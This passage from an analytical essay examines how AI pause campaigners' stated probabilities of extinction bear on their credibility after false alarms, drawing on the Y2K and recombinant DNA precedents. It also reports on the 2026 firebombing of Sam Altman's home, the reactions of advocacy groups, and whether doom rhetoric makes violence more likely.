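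A critic of PauseAI objected to comparisons with regulated industries, arguing that safety rules there mostly rest on statistics and not on "multiplications of subjective-Bayesian guesses". The public can therefore accept strict rules for aircraft without treating a guess about AI the same way. A PauseAI supporter replied that even a 1% chance of killing bystanders would be unacceptable in any other industry. That is true, but the critic was questioning how anyone knows the chance is 1%.

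The figure also leads people to weigh the risk against the benefits. A company can point to possible cures for cancer, and the campaigner then has to argue about whether a pause is worth delaying them. MIRI can mostly avoid that argument, though anyone who rejects its estimate will still raise it.

Campaigners who cite a survey's risk estimate also have to defend the survey. An opponent can point to the newer survey's low response rate and broad question, or quote the superforecasters' much lower estimates. The moderate-risk case can withstand some of this criticism, because halving the survey's 10% still leaves the 5% that Elmore considers more than enough. The near-certainty case fails if a critic gets MIRI's 90% down to 45%, even though almost every other campaigner would consider 45% enough to justify a pause.

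### False alarms

A commenter on *AI pause can be the best course of action* warned that campaigns against one harmless model after another could make the idea of a pause a "laughing stock". Gloor agreed that timing matters.

The more confidently a campaigner predicts that a new model will cause a catastrophe, the more credibility she loses if it turns out to be harmless. Suppose Anna says the model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Ben says 99%. Anna has then given a harmless outcome a 90% chance, and Ben has given it 1%. If the model turns out to be harmless, a listener who trusted them equally beforehand should now think Anna's estimate is 90 times as likely to be right as Ben's.

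But Anna would lose credibility if she kept repeating her warning and no harm followed. If ten models each carried a 10% risk, the chance that all ten would be harmless would be 35% (0.9¹⁰). For thirty models it would be about 4%, so if all thirty proved harmless, her listeners would have good reason to think she had overestimated the risk.

A harmless release does not count against people who said the danger lies in later systems, whether they predicted near-certain doom or only a moderate risk. Most of the prominent warnings are about later systems. Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that extent, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. MIRI's prediction is about superintelligence. Both would have expected humanity to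 survive today's models, so its survival so far does not support a sceptic's case against them.

Campaigners have to make this clear before a release, since it will sound like an excuse afterwards. The message is also awkward to combine with a demand to stop the next model, because most listeners will assume that a campaigner who wants to stop a model thinks it is deadly.

Deadlines create a similar problem. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. If they aren't, his statement will still be defensible because he said "could", but many people will remember it as a failed prediction. Hubinger's estimate is safer in this respect, since a 10% risk over ten years leaves a 90% chance that humanity will still be here in 2036.

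A successful pause might also look like a false alarm. The PauseAI supporter who defended the 1% figure said he would happily accept the damage to his reputation if everyone survived, and that they might survive because of the campaign. The critic replied that lost credibility would itself raise the risk if dangerous AI arrived later than campaigners expected. The critic has the stronger argument, because the lost credibility would harm everyone who needed a later warning to be believed, not only the supporter.

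*On AI Doom* describes two precedents. Before the year 2000, governments and companies spent an estimated $300–600 billion fixing computers that might have misread the new date. Little went wrong, and much of the public decided the danger had been a hoax, although many systems would have failed without the repairs. In 1974, biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 1975 they agreed to resume under new safety rules. People generally remember this as responsible science. The biologists had stopped because they did not know how large the risk was, so they could resume without admitting that a prediction had failed. Their pause was also short and voluntary, which a worldwide halt to AI training would not be.

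### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It landed on a metal gate and started a small fire, but nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing it. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he faces state and federal charges. The accusations have not been proven in court.

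Police found a document titled "Your Last Warning" on the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, it discussed AI's supposed danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Local News Matters reports that, according to federal authorities, it also advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. *On AI Doom* describes his belief as "near-certain extinction", which fits the wording in the complaint, though that wording gives no probability. His language had hardened over time. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* quotes him as writing, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

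PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), it said the suspect had joined its public chat forum on Discord about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. It said he had no other involvement, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). StopAI also condemned the violence and said he had never been a member, Goldman reports. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026).

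The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman’s home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) reports that Altman asked people to tone down anti-AI rhetoric. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures went further and accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. Their suspicion is understandable, because the suspect in the attempted firebombing had spent time in an online community for people worried about AI, and someone who thinks everyone is about to die may feel entitled to do almost anything. These figures can also easily quote Yudkowsky's willingness to have governments bomb rogue data centres, although he was writing about states enforcing a treaty.

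In their defence, the pause groups ask people to lobby and protest, and killing one executive would not stop AI development. People in the industry have also warned of doom. *On AI Doom* quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably lead to the end of the world". If such warnings contribute to violence, campaigners are not the only people responsible for them.

Giving a lower probability of doom may not reduce the risk of violence either. A 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a person looking for a reason to attack someone might see that as reason enough. Explicitly rejecting violence and offering useful, lawful work may do more to restrain such a person than a lower estimate would.

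One case can't settle whether claims of near-certain doom make violence more likely. The suspect may have become violent because of what he read, or he may have sought out the most extreme claims because he was already inclined to violence. Nobody knows how many people have accepted those claims and harmed no one. Even if the number were known to be a million, a single attack would be compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 5.6 per million, a range far too wide for a comparison with people who put the risk at 10%. The gunfire near Altman's home two days later shouldn't be counted as a second case without evidence that fear of AI was the motive.

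The attack still affected the credibility of moderate campaigners. Goldman's article introduced PauseAI and StopAI together as groups "facing questions" after the attack, even though the two had split over whether to break the law.
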